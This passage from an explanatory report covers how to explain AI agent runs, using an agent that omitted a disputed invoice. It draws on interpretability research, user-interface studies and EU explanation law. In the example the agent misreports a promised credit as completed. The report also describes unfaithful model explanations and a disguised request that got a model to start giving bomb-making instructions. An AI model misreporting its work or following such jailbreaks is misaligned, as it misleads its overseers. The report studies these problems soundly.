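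Hidden reasoning affects the dependency graph too. With OpenAI's models, reasoning from one model call can be in the context of the next. One setting limits this to the current turn, but all five calls in the finance run belong to the same turn, so the context of call 4 may include reasoning from calls 1 to 3 that the operator has only in encrypted form, or not at all. The graph should include that reasoning as an item with unknown content. OpenAI's response includes the setting used, so the harness can record it. Reasoning doesn't carry over between model families, so if an operator tests the finance run by switching families at call 4, the switch also removes the earlier reasoning.

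### The sentence about the email

Suppose the finance agent uses an open-weight model and the trace contains the full reasoning quoted at the start, including "The email says the $8,500 will be credited, so I'll leave that one out." This shows more than the bare trace did. Judging by the text, the model hadn't lost track of the list when it omitted the invoice, because it first wrote that it would leave the invoice out. The content of the email also reached the reasoning, since nothing else in the context mentions a credit.

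It doesn't establish that the email was the whole reason. The earlier reruns suggested that the word "disputed" also had a small effect, and the reasoning mentions neither this nor the company's instructions, whose effect nobody has tested. By Barez and colleagues' standard, the sentence would be incomplete even if everything in it were true.

To test separately whether the expression depended on the sentence, the operator can change the sentence to "The $8,500 is still owed, so I'll include it" and let the model continue. If the expression then usually contains three invoices, the model was following its text. Together with the reruns in which the operator replaced the email, this result would support a path from the email to the sentence and from the sentence to the expression.

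If the model still leaves the invoice out, it may have decided to do so before writing the sentence, or it may have gone back to the email, which is still in its context and contradicts the edited text. Replacing the email as well would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then includes the invoice, the email could probably affect the expression without the sentence.

Until someone has run these tests, a summary for the manager can include the sentence "Before calculating the total, the model wrote that it was leaving out the $8,500 invoice because an email said it would be credited." The words "the model wrote that" keep the sentence faithful to the record.

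## Looking inside the model for the reason

If the finance model still leaves out the invoice after the operator edits its reasoning, its internal state may have made that omission likely before it wrote anything. Measuring that state might reveal this, but reading the model's text can't.

A model's network is a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token in its context. These numbers are called activations. Someone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network, can record the activations, change them and let the model continue. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses such experiments to work out how a model computes its output. Companies don't release the weights of most leading models, so an operator who uses one through a provider's interface can't run these experiments.

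### Reading an answer before the reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. They tested five small open-weight models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each probe is a direction,

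w = μ_yes − μ_no,

where μ_yes is the average activation before reasoning that ended in "yes", and μ_no is the average before reasoning that ended in "no". The closer a new activation points to the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The table gives the probes' AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Question | AUC, lowest and highest of five models | Average gain in accuracy from written reasoning |
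|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the logic answers were hardest to predict because the models worked them out while writing. But reasoning helped almost as much with the sport questions, where the probes predicted the answers well.

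A probe may detect something that accompanies the answer without causing it. To test for this, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations while the models wrote their reasoning. This flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w. The random pushes still flipped up to about half of the answers, because a badly disrupted model guesses. Neither kind of push flipped many answers in a reasoning model they also tested.

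Some steered models made up facts to fit the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then accepted an implausible sentence about him. Others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

A model can still change an answer that a probe has read early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. They also steered the models throughout the reasoning, so the steering results don't show that a model's state before reasoning determined its answer.

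To train a probe for the missing invoice, an operator would need hundreds of runs with different invoices and emails. Repeating model call 4 wouldn't help, because the 20 unchanged reruns had the same context and therefore, apart from rounding, the same activations before the first new token. This was true even of the one rerun that included the invoice, so the state before the reasoning made the omission likely but can't have made it certain. A probe that predicted omissions well would show how early an omission became likely, without showing why.

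### Testing the concepts behind an answer

To look for reasons, researchers break an activation down into parts that they can label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant, with most of the a's equal to zero.

Each direction d is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages where it is most active. One feature might respond to disputed payments and another to currencies.

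Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used features to test whether a model's reasoning involves the concepts that its answer depends on. They ran five open-weight models on four sets of questions:

1. The model answers directly, and the researchers record which features are active at the answer.
2. The model answers after writing out its reasoning, and they record the active features again.
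3. They remove the features found in both runs from the direct run, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. The shared features therefore matter, but the amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor guide to how much. Of the cases with above-average overlap, 54% also had an above-average effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. (The averages here are medians.)

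This test can't rule out that the model chose its answer first and then wrote reasoning to justify it, because such a model could use the same concepts in both runs and still pass. The researchers did check that the shared features weren't simply markers for the chosen answer. They also found influential features whose concepts were absent from the written reasoning.

Labels can be hard to interpret too. For a question about Chinese folk art, one shared feature responded to exam-style text and Chinese-to-English translations. That describes when the feature is active, not how it helped the model choose answer B.

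Even so, a test of this kind could help show whether two reasons share an internal route, which replacing text in the context can't do. The reruns of model call 4 suggested that the email and the word "disputed" overlap as reasons for leaving out the invoice. If both activate a feature for money the company won't have to pay, suppressing that feature should bring the invoice back into the total, even with the email and the word unchanged.

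### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced whole routes through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, starts with a replacement model, a copy in which 30 million features replace the parts of the network that process each token separately. The copy reuses the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. "Error nodes" make up the difference between the copy's activations and the original's.

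For one prompt and one output token, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. They drop the weak links and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, which they treat as a hypothesis and test by changing features in the original model. For example, the graph suggested that the model used Texas features to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they replaced those features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento".

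Their best-known example is 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel routes that combine to give 95. One estimates the size of the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other works out the last digit, using a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the explanation wasn't faithful to the computation. Both included 6 + 9, but the graph shows a rough estimate where the model described carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate part of its training.

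In another example, the model needed a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the prompt suggested an answer. The graph indicates that the model worked backwards, choosing an intermediate number that led to the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning changed to match.

An attribution graph differs from the dependency graph of an agent's run in several ways:

| | Dependency graph | Attribution graph |
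|---|---|---|
| Covers | The whole run | One token that the model generated |
| Nodes | Steps and data | Features, input tokens, error nodes and the output |
| Edges | What each step used, produced or relied on | How strongly one node raised or lowered another |
| Source | The trace | The model's weights and activations |
| Main test | Changing the context or a step and rerunning | Changing features inside the model |

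Model call 4 is one node in the dependency graph, but explaining the expression it wrote would require a separate attribution graph for every token. The most useful of these graphs would probably be the one for the closing bracket after 9,500, where the model could have written "+ 8,500" instead.

Even that graph might not show the reason. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to the email or to the word "disputed". In the cosine example, it didn't explain why the model used the suggested answer at all.

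Another problem is that the graph contains only active features. When a disguised request led the model to begin giving bomb-making instructions, the graph didn't show why the refusal features had stayed inactive. The researchers had to form a hypothesis by comparing it with graphs for other prompts. An operator might similarly compare model call 4 with a version that includes the third invoice.

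Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work to analyze. A prompt containing tool descriptions, three invoices and an email would be far longer.

### Training models to report on themselves

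Explaining a model's output would take much less work if the model could describe its own computation accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences by training them on choices made by 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character's choices were based on five attributes with randomly assigned weights, which never appeared in the training data. The researchers then asked the models to describe their new preferences.

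| What the models reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before it | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations between the weights the models reported and those inferred from their choices. Versions never trained on the new preferences scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The best scores come close to those of people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, though a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim the models introspected. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions.

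In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a question closer to the finance manager's. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether, and how, removing the hint would change the original model's answer. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without training. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% with the same training, which suggests that the copy benefited from sharing the original's internals.

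The copy did less well at predicting the effect of replacing part of the original's activations, getting 64.0% of its predictions exactly right. Li and colleagues write that people must check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

A finance model trained this way could estimate, without 20 reruns, whether it would have included the invoice if the email had been missing. But the error rate was already about one in six for a one-line hint in a multiple-choice question, which is much simpler than the context of model call 4.

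Other researchers plant a known state in a model's activations and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can answer such questions accurately "in some circumstances". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), explaining in the prompt how a model might access its earlier states raised detection of planted concepts to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. With the best prompts, accuracy reached 84.0%.

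Models can also notice a disturbance without being able to name it reliably, as in work by Lederman and Mahowald described in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026).

A planted state can affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a planted "pain" state that changed what models did and that researchers could read from the activations. A model could be trained to name the state perfectly, but without that training, models reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

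*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a useful standard for self-reports by requiring them to be accurate and to depend causally, through a route inside the model, on the state they describe. A model that infers its reason by rereading its own output fails this standard, even if it infers correctly. The finance agent may be making this kind of inference when it blames the email.

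### Whether another analyst would agree

A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that carries out a particular task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether analysts using the same software with different reasonable settings would find the same circuit. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name.

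Mahale varied seven choices, including how to switch off a connection and how to score the effect. This gave 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. The chance that two analyses disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of analyses that led to claim c and N is the total number.

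The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that many components were responsible, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was that a few components were responsible, mainly in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections. Holding the scoring method constant, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

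The 73.2% partly reflects differences in size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most. The rate for random circuits of the same size was 38.2%, so the analyses did find something real, but 27.1% is still a lot of disagreement about a simple question.

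The study covers one small, old model and one task, and didn't test attribution graphs. Mahale proposes that anyone who relies on a circuit-level claim should report the share of reasonable analyses that support it. A high share would show that the claim is repeatable, but Mahale's work on agent steps notes that stable evidence can still track the wrong thing.

### Agents on live websites

Few published studies apply these methods to real agent runs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work as limited to toy environments or static settings. It studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 300 tasks on live websites. The model had to choose each action from a list, but in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have.

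A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering the model later, as it began to specify the page element, corrected up to 85% of them but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. At those rates, invalid actions would fall from about 33% of all actions to 10%.

The researchers still couldn't explain the errors. When they adjusted selected components of the network instead, the best combination corrected only 8.9% of them. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced no features clearly connected to the errors. Corrupting the list of actions had inconsistent effects, because in half of the valid steps the model had already used the same page element and could recover it from its history.

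Aghzal and colleagues also found that when they changed the list's text format, the probe's predictions became much worse and steering lost much of its effect.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a probe on a model's activations could detect whether one tool call's output supplied an argument for a later call. In the finance run, such a probe might connect the exchange-rate lookup to the calculator, but it would miss the third invoice, as matching numbers would.

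For now, an operator with an open-weight model could probably get more use from a probe as an alarm than as an explanation. If the probe predicted that the model was about to leave out a search result, the harness could pause the run so that the manager could say whether disputed invoices count. The operator would have to retest the alarm whenever the invoice format changed.

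## Presenting explanations to users and operators

People with a reason to open the record of the finance run have very different amounts of time to read it. The finance manager wants to check one figure before putting it into a budget. An operator may supervise hundreds of runs and can look closely at only a few. A developer already knows that something went wrong and may spend an hour finding out where.

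### What each person should see first

The manager should first see what could change the decision, in this case the missing invoice. The agent can explain later how it searched for invoices, if the manager asks.

An operator has to choose which runs to open. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. A screen for operators could help by listing the decisions a person should confirm. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether software can pick out such decisions in programming sessions. Each entry gives the decision, its effect, the choice the user has to confirm, and the smallest set of evidence needed to judge it. For the finance run, an entry might read: "Left out an $8,500 invoice. This lowers the total by €7,820. Do disputed invoices count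 as spending?" The evidence would be the invoice, the email and the calculator's expression. The paper's test cases come from sessions in which a user later objected, so they don't include bad decisions that nobody noticed.

Developers need the individual steps and a way to change them. AGDebugger, the tool described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets them edit any message in a failed run and restart the agents from there. Six people with experience of language models had 15 minutes per run to find errors, and spent about 10 minutes reading before trying an edit. Eight others started with a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer. They rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5, but only two of them got the exact answer. *DiLLS* (2026) addresses the reading time by giving developers a summary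 of the agents' activities, which they can expand into summaries of single actions and then the full details.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations raised people's agreement with an AI system whether or not it was right. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites later work suggesting that explanations help only when people can verify the answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people do this only if it takes little enough effort. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if it makes the answer easier to check.

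*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the system.

| What people saw | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
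|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Sources alone moved people in the right direction whether the system was right or wrong, but adding an explanation undid most of that benefit when the system was wrong. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

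Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% of the time when it didn't. This is a good reason to include amounts in explanations. A manager who reads "found three invoices" next to "added two invoices" might spot the problem without opening anything.

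Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied people who couldn't check an AI's answers themselves. They asked 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge its answers to difficult entrance-exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also saw an argument for it, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. People who saw both arguments also accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, 67.7% compared with 60.4%.

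Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved both figures, but in their results summaries of the model's reasoning also improved both, by less (51.0% and 66.0%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between two-sided explanations and no explanation could easily be chance. Two-sided explanations are still easy to try. For the finance run, the case for leaving out the invoice is the promised credit, and the case against is that the supplier may not have issued that credit yet.

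### Checking an agent's work

Plans can be as persuasive as explanations. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent, which used the now very old GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan before acting. Three of the six plans had flaws. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one.

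Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and their edits made good plans slightly worse on average. Letting them approve or correct each action clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan for which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. That task's success rate rose from about 5% to 23%. Involving people in both stages also increased their workload, which reduces the benefit of having an agent.

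*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. The first used the agent's standard display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

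The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with phrases that open screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because the sequence of steps can be sensible even when one of them was done badly. In the finance run, "find invoices, check emails, get rate, calculate" looks faultless. The differences between the displays are only suggestive, since each display came with different tasks and people saw just 23 wrong answers with each.

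For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their wrong answer. The study had only 12 participants, too few to tell whether the interface improves accuracy by a useful amount or not at all. The rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a tidier display may increase people's confidence more than their understanding.

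### From the answer to its evidence

When people can select a value and see its inputs highlighted, they don't have to search for them. In the Fluid system, as Bond and colleagues describe it, hovering over a value briefly highlights related data, and clicking keeps the highlighting in place while the reader explores. In a chart of British government actions on climate risks, for example, hovering over part of a bar highlights the matching rows in a table and displays a paragraph listing the risks involved. In earlier work, Bond and colleagues found that 81% of the queries they tested ran fast enough to feel instantaneous, compared with 25% for an older method. That speed makes the technique practical but doesn't show that readers catch more errors.

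Highlighting the inputs to the €19,780 figure would miss the third invoice, as matching numbers did. Bond and colleagues' display can also hide table rows that didn't contribute to a chart. This reduces clutter, but in the finance run it would remove the one row the manager needs.

There is better evidence for collapsing a run to the few steps that matter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled the steps in 96 runs of web agents and found that only 25% were necessary to trace or verify the answer. Their system uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter, then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant parts. The model missed 14% of the pages that people had labelled as evidence.

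Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, four right and four wrong. They used HANSEL for half the answers and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other half, and could see the full list of steps in both. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference too small to show that HANSEL improved accuracy. People could also correct a mistake directly on the page, for example by changing the city in an apartment search.

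HANSEL instructs the model to discard abandoned plans and blocked pages. That is sensible for a search that found nothing useful, but collapsed displays and summaries should both keep failed steps that could affect the answer.

A graph can also be a useful display for people who helped make it. In *Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025), an analyst draws the steps of a data analysis as a graph and a language model writes the code for each step. Twelve students found this helpful for organising their work and preferred it to ChatGPT. Unlike a manager who opens the graph of an agent's run, however, the students already knew what each step was for.

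Linking each sentence of a summary to the trace lets people check one claim without reading the whole trace. In AgentGraph, by Wu and colleagues, a "Trace" button opens the log lines behind any part of the graph. The evidence from users is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got middling results with phrases that opened screenshots, and some people found the agent's process hard to follow when the text presented its steps out of order. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source, so important facts shouldn't be available only behind a link.

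### Marking origins and omissions

A display can mark each link as recorded by the software, inferred afterwards, or claimed by the agent. None of the user studies above tested such labels, but one result suggests that readers need them, because readers evidently can't tell where an explanation came from by how helpful it seems. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the answer existed, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning texts that the answering model had generated before it answered.

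The marks should be words, since a manager is unlikely to learn that a dashed line means "inferred". They should also include the basis for the inference, because "inferred from matching amounts" and "inferred from 20 reruns" deserve different amounts of trust.

The case for showing omissions is stronger. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays made the results look more certain than they were. Participants also wanted to see alternatives that the agent hadn't explored. A display can't list all of these, but it can include the exclusions that a summary should keep.

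### Three levels for €19,780

Participants in the same study wanted an overview from which they could open the details. For the finance run, the overview can be one sentence:

> Third-quarter cloud spending was €19,780, but this leaves out an $8,500 invoice marked "disputed"; with it, the total would be €27,600.

A manager who reads nothing else now knows which decision needs checking. A click opens a short list that shows where each line came from and links it to its evidence.

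| Line in the list | Origin | What a click opens |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator worked out (12,000 + 9,500) × 0.92 = 19,780 | Recorded | The calculator's input and output |
| The amounts come from two invoices and the rate from the exchange-rate service | Inferred from matching numbers | The invoices and the service's output |
| The total leaves out a third invoice, for $8,500 | Inferred by comparing the search results with the calculation | The third invoice beside the expression |
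| An email promising a credit probably contributed to the omission | Inferred from reruns | The counts: 19 of 20 runs left the invoice out with the original email, 6 of 20 with a neutral one |
| "The supplier has credited it" | Claimed by the agent; the record shows only a promise | The agent's reply beside the email |
| The agent searched for invoices once | Recorded | The search and its results |

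Below the list, the display could show the question "Should disputed invoices count?" If the manager chooses yes, ordinary software can recalculate the total, much as HANSEL's users could correct a search on the spot.

The last level is the graph, for an auditor or developer. It can first show the three invoices, the email, the rate, model call 4, the expression, the calculator and the answer, with the other steps collapsed. Labelled lines show that model call 4 read all three invoices and the email. Only two invoices have lines showing that their amounts went into the expression. The third invoice stays visible with the label "read, not added", even when someone selects €19,780. Opening model call 4 displays its full context, including the company's instructions. A developer could then edit an item and rerun the call, as AGDebugger's users did.

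An operator who supervises many such runs would see only the opening sentence of each explanation. Runs that left out large amounts or ignored failed tool calls should appear first.

### Testing a display with people

Asking people which display they like is a poor test of which one helps them most. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports that people found error messages rewritten by a language model clearer and more helpful than the originals, but didn't reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster.

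A better test is to plant errors and see who finds them. Lim, Shin and Hong did this with GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. They presented each solution in six formats, added a single error to some of the versions, and asked 50 people to find it. These are the results for four of the formats:

| Format | Chosen as the favourite | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct version |
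|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was among the worst for locating errors. Each person judged each format only once, so the differences in false alarms may reflect only a few people's judgments. If the rates held up, an operator checking 1,000 runs, 20 of them wrong, would investigate about 75 correct runs unnecessarily at a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, and about 204 at a rate of 20.8%.

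For the finance agent, the planted errors should include a missing invoice, a rate from the wrong date and a promised credit described as completed. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, so a display could pass their test and still hide the $8,500. The test also needs correct runs, because otherwise someone who distrusts every run would get a perfect score.

Researchers should time everyone, including people who give the wrong answer, because a display can save time by making people careless. HANSEL still saved about 45 seconds when all attempts were counted. Researchers should also record how confident people are when they miss an error, and whether people who find an error can fix it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures whether errors get fixed as the share of wrong answers that the model corrects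 after a user's feedback.

Most of the agent studies described here were too small to determine whether a display improves accuracy. Suppose people catch 50% of wrong answers with an old display and 65% with a new one. A study would need about 170 independent judgements of wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

Catching an agent's errors doesn't show that people understand why it acted as it did. To test understanding, researchers can ask people to predict what the agent would do if an input changed, then compare the predictions with reruns. None of the studies above did this. In the invented reruns of model call 4, the model left out the invoice 30% of the time with a neutral email, 85% of the time with the status changed to "open", and 5% of the time with both changes. Someone with no idea might guess 50% each time and be off by an average of 33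 percentage points. Someone who has learned from the display that the email mattered most might guess 25%, 90% and 5%, and be off by an average of about 3 points. Participants shouldn't see the rerun counts before guessing, or the test will measure only memory.

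## What the law and auditors require

Under the rules discussed here, nobody has a right to an explanation of the €19,780, because a company's cloud spending, unlike a refused loan, isn't a decision about a person.

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank's agent reads her payslips and account statements and finds a monthly salary of €2,400, freelance income of €600 and debt payments of €840. The agent leaves out the freelance income, which is described as "irregular" in a note in her file, and calculates that debt payments take up 35% of her income. It recommends refusal because the bank's limit is 30%. An employee reads the recommendation and refuses the loan. The figure would have been 28% with the freelance income included.

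The applicant will want to know why the bank refused her and whether she can challenge the decision. An auditor may want to check how the bank treats freelance income in general, and a public authority may want to check whether the agent complies with the law.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change the classification, even if an employee makes the final decision. Kowalski also reports that, under the guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint output influences a decision.

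*Article 86*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Here, that is the bank. If another company built the agent, that company has no obligation to the applicant under this article. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

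The explanation has two elements: what part the AI system played in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision itself. The bank might write:

> An AI agent calculated that your debt payments take up 35% of your income and recommended refusal. An employee reviewed the recommendation and refused the loan because our limit is 30%. The calculation included your salary but not your freelance income of €600 a month.

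Whether the bank owes her the last sentence depends on how one reads the article. Mahale argues that neither element covers how the system produced its output, so the bank could probably stop after the second sentence. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must help people recognise a violation of their rights, and should therefore include the data used and how the system reached the outcome. It is campaigning for official guidelines that adopt this view. Mahale's reading is closer to the article's wording, but the applicant could do little with an explanation that left out the €600, and it would be hard to call such an explanation "meaningful".

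### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general provisions, including Article 86 on Mahale's reading |
| 2 December 2027 | For Annex III systems: technical documentation (Article 11), logging (Article 12) and information for deployers (Article 13) |
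| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI covered by certain product safety laws |

Mahale points out that this leaves a gap of about sixteen months in which the applicant has a right to an explanation but the Act doesn't yet require anyone to keep the records behind it. The official text supports the date, since the amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the right to an explanation (Article 86) is in Chapter IX.

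Two other provisions, which Mahale doesn't discuss, make it less certain that the applicant can use the right yet. One is Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. Nearly all of it is postponed too, because it belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III. A bank could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list isn't in a postponed section.

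The other obstacle, which may be bigger, is the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed date, the article applies "this Regulation" to the companies involved only if the system's design later changes significantly. Any agent that a bank uses in 2026 is such a system. Read literally, the exemption could cover Article 86, perhaps even after December 2027. But the regulation's introduction presents the exemption mainly as a way to let companies keep selling and using existing systems without new requirements or certification, not as a way to limit the rights of people affected by them.

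Lawyers don't seem to have debated this publicly. A consumer manual from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but it predates the amendment. Kowalski describes the postponement without mentioning Article 86, as does the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A cautious bank would assume it already owes the explanation.

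### The data protection route

The applicant may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the consequences. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

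The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in its introduction, which isn't binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) says scholars are divided over whether the GDPR creates a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

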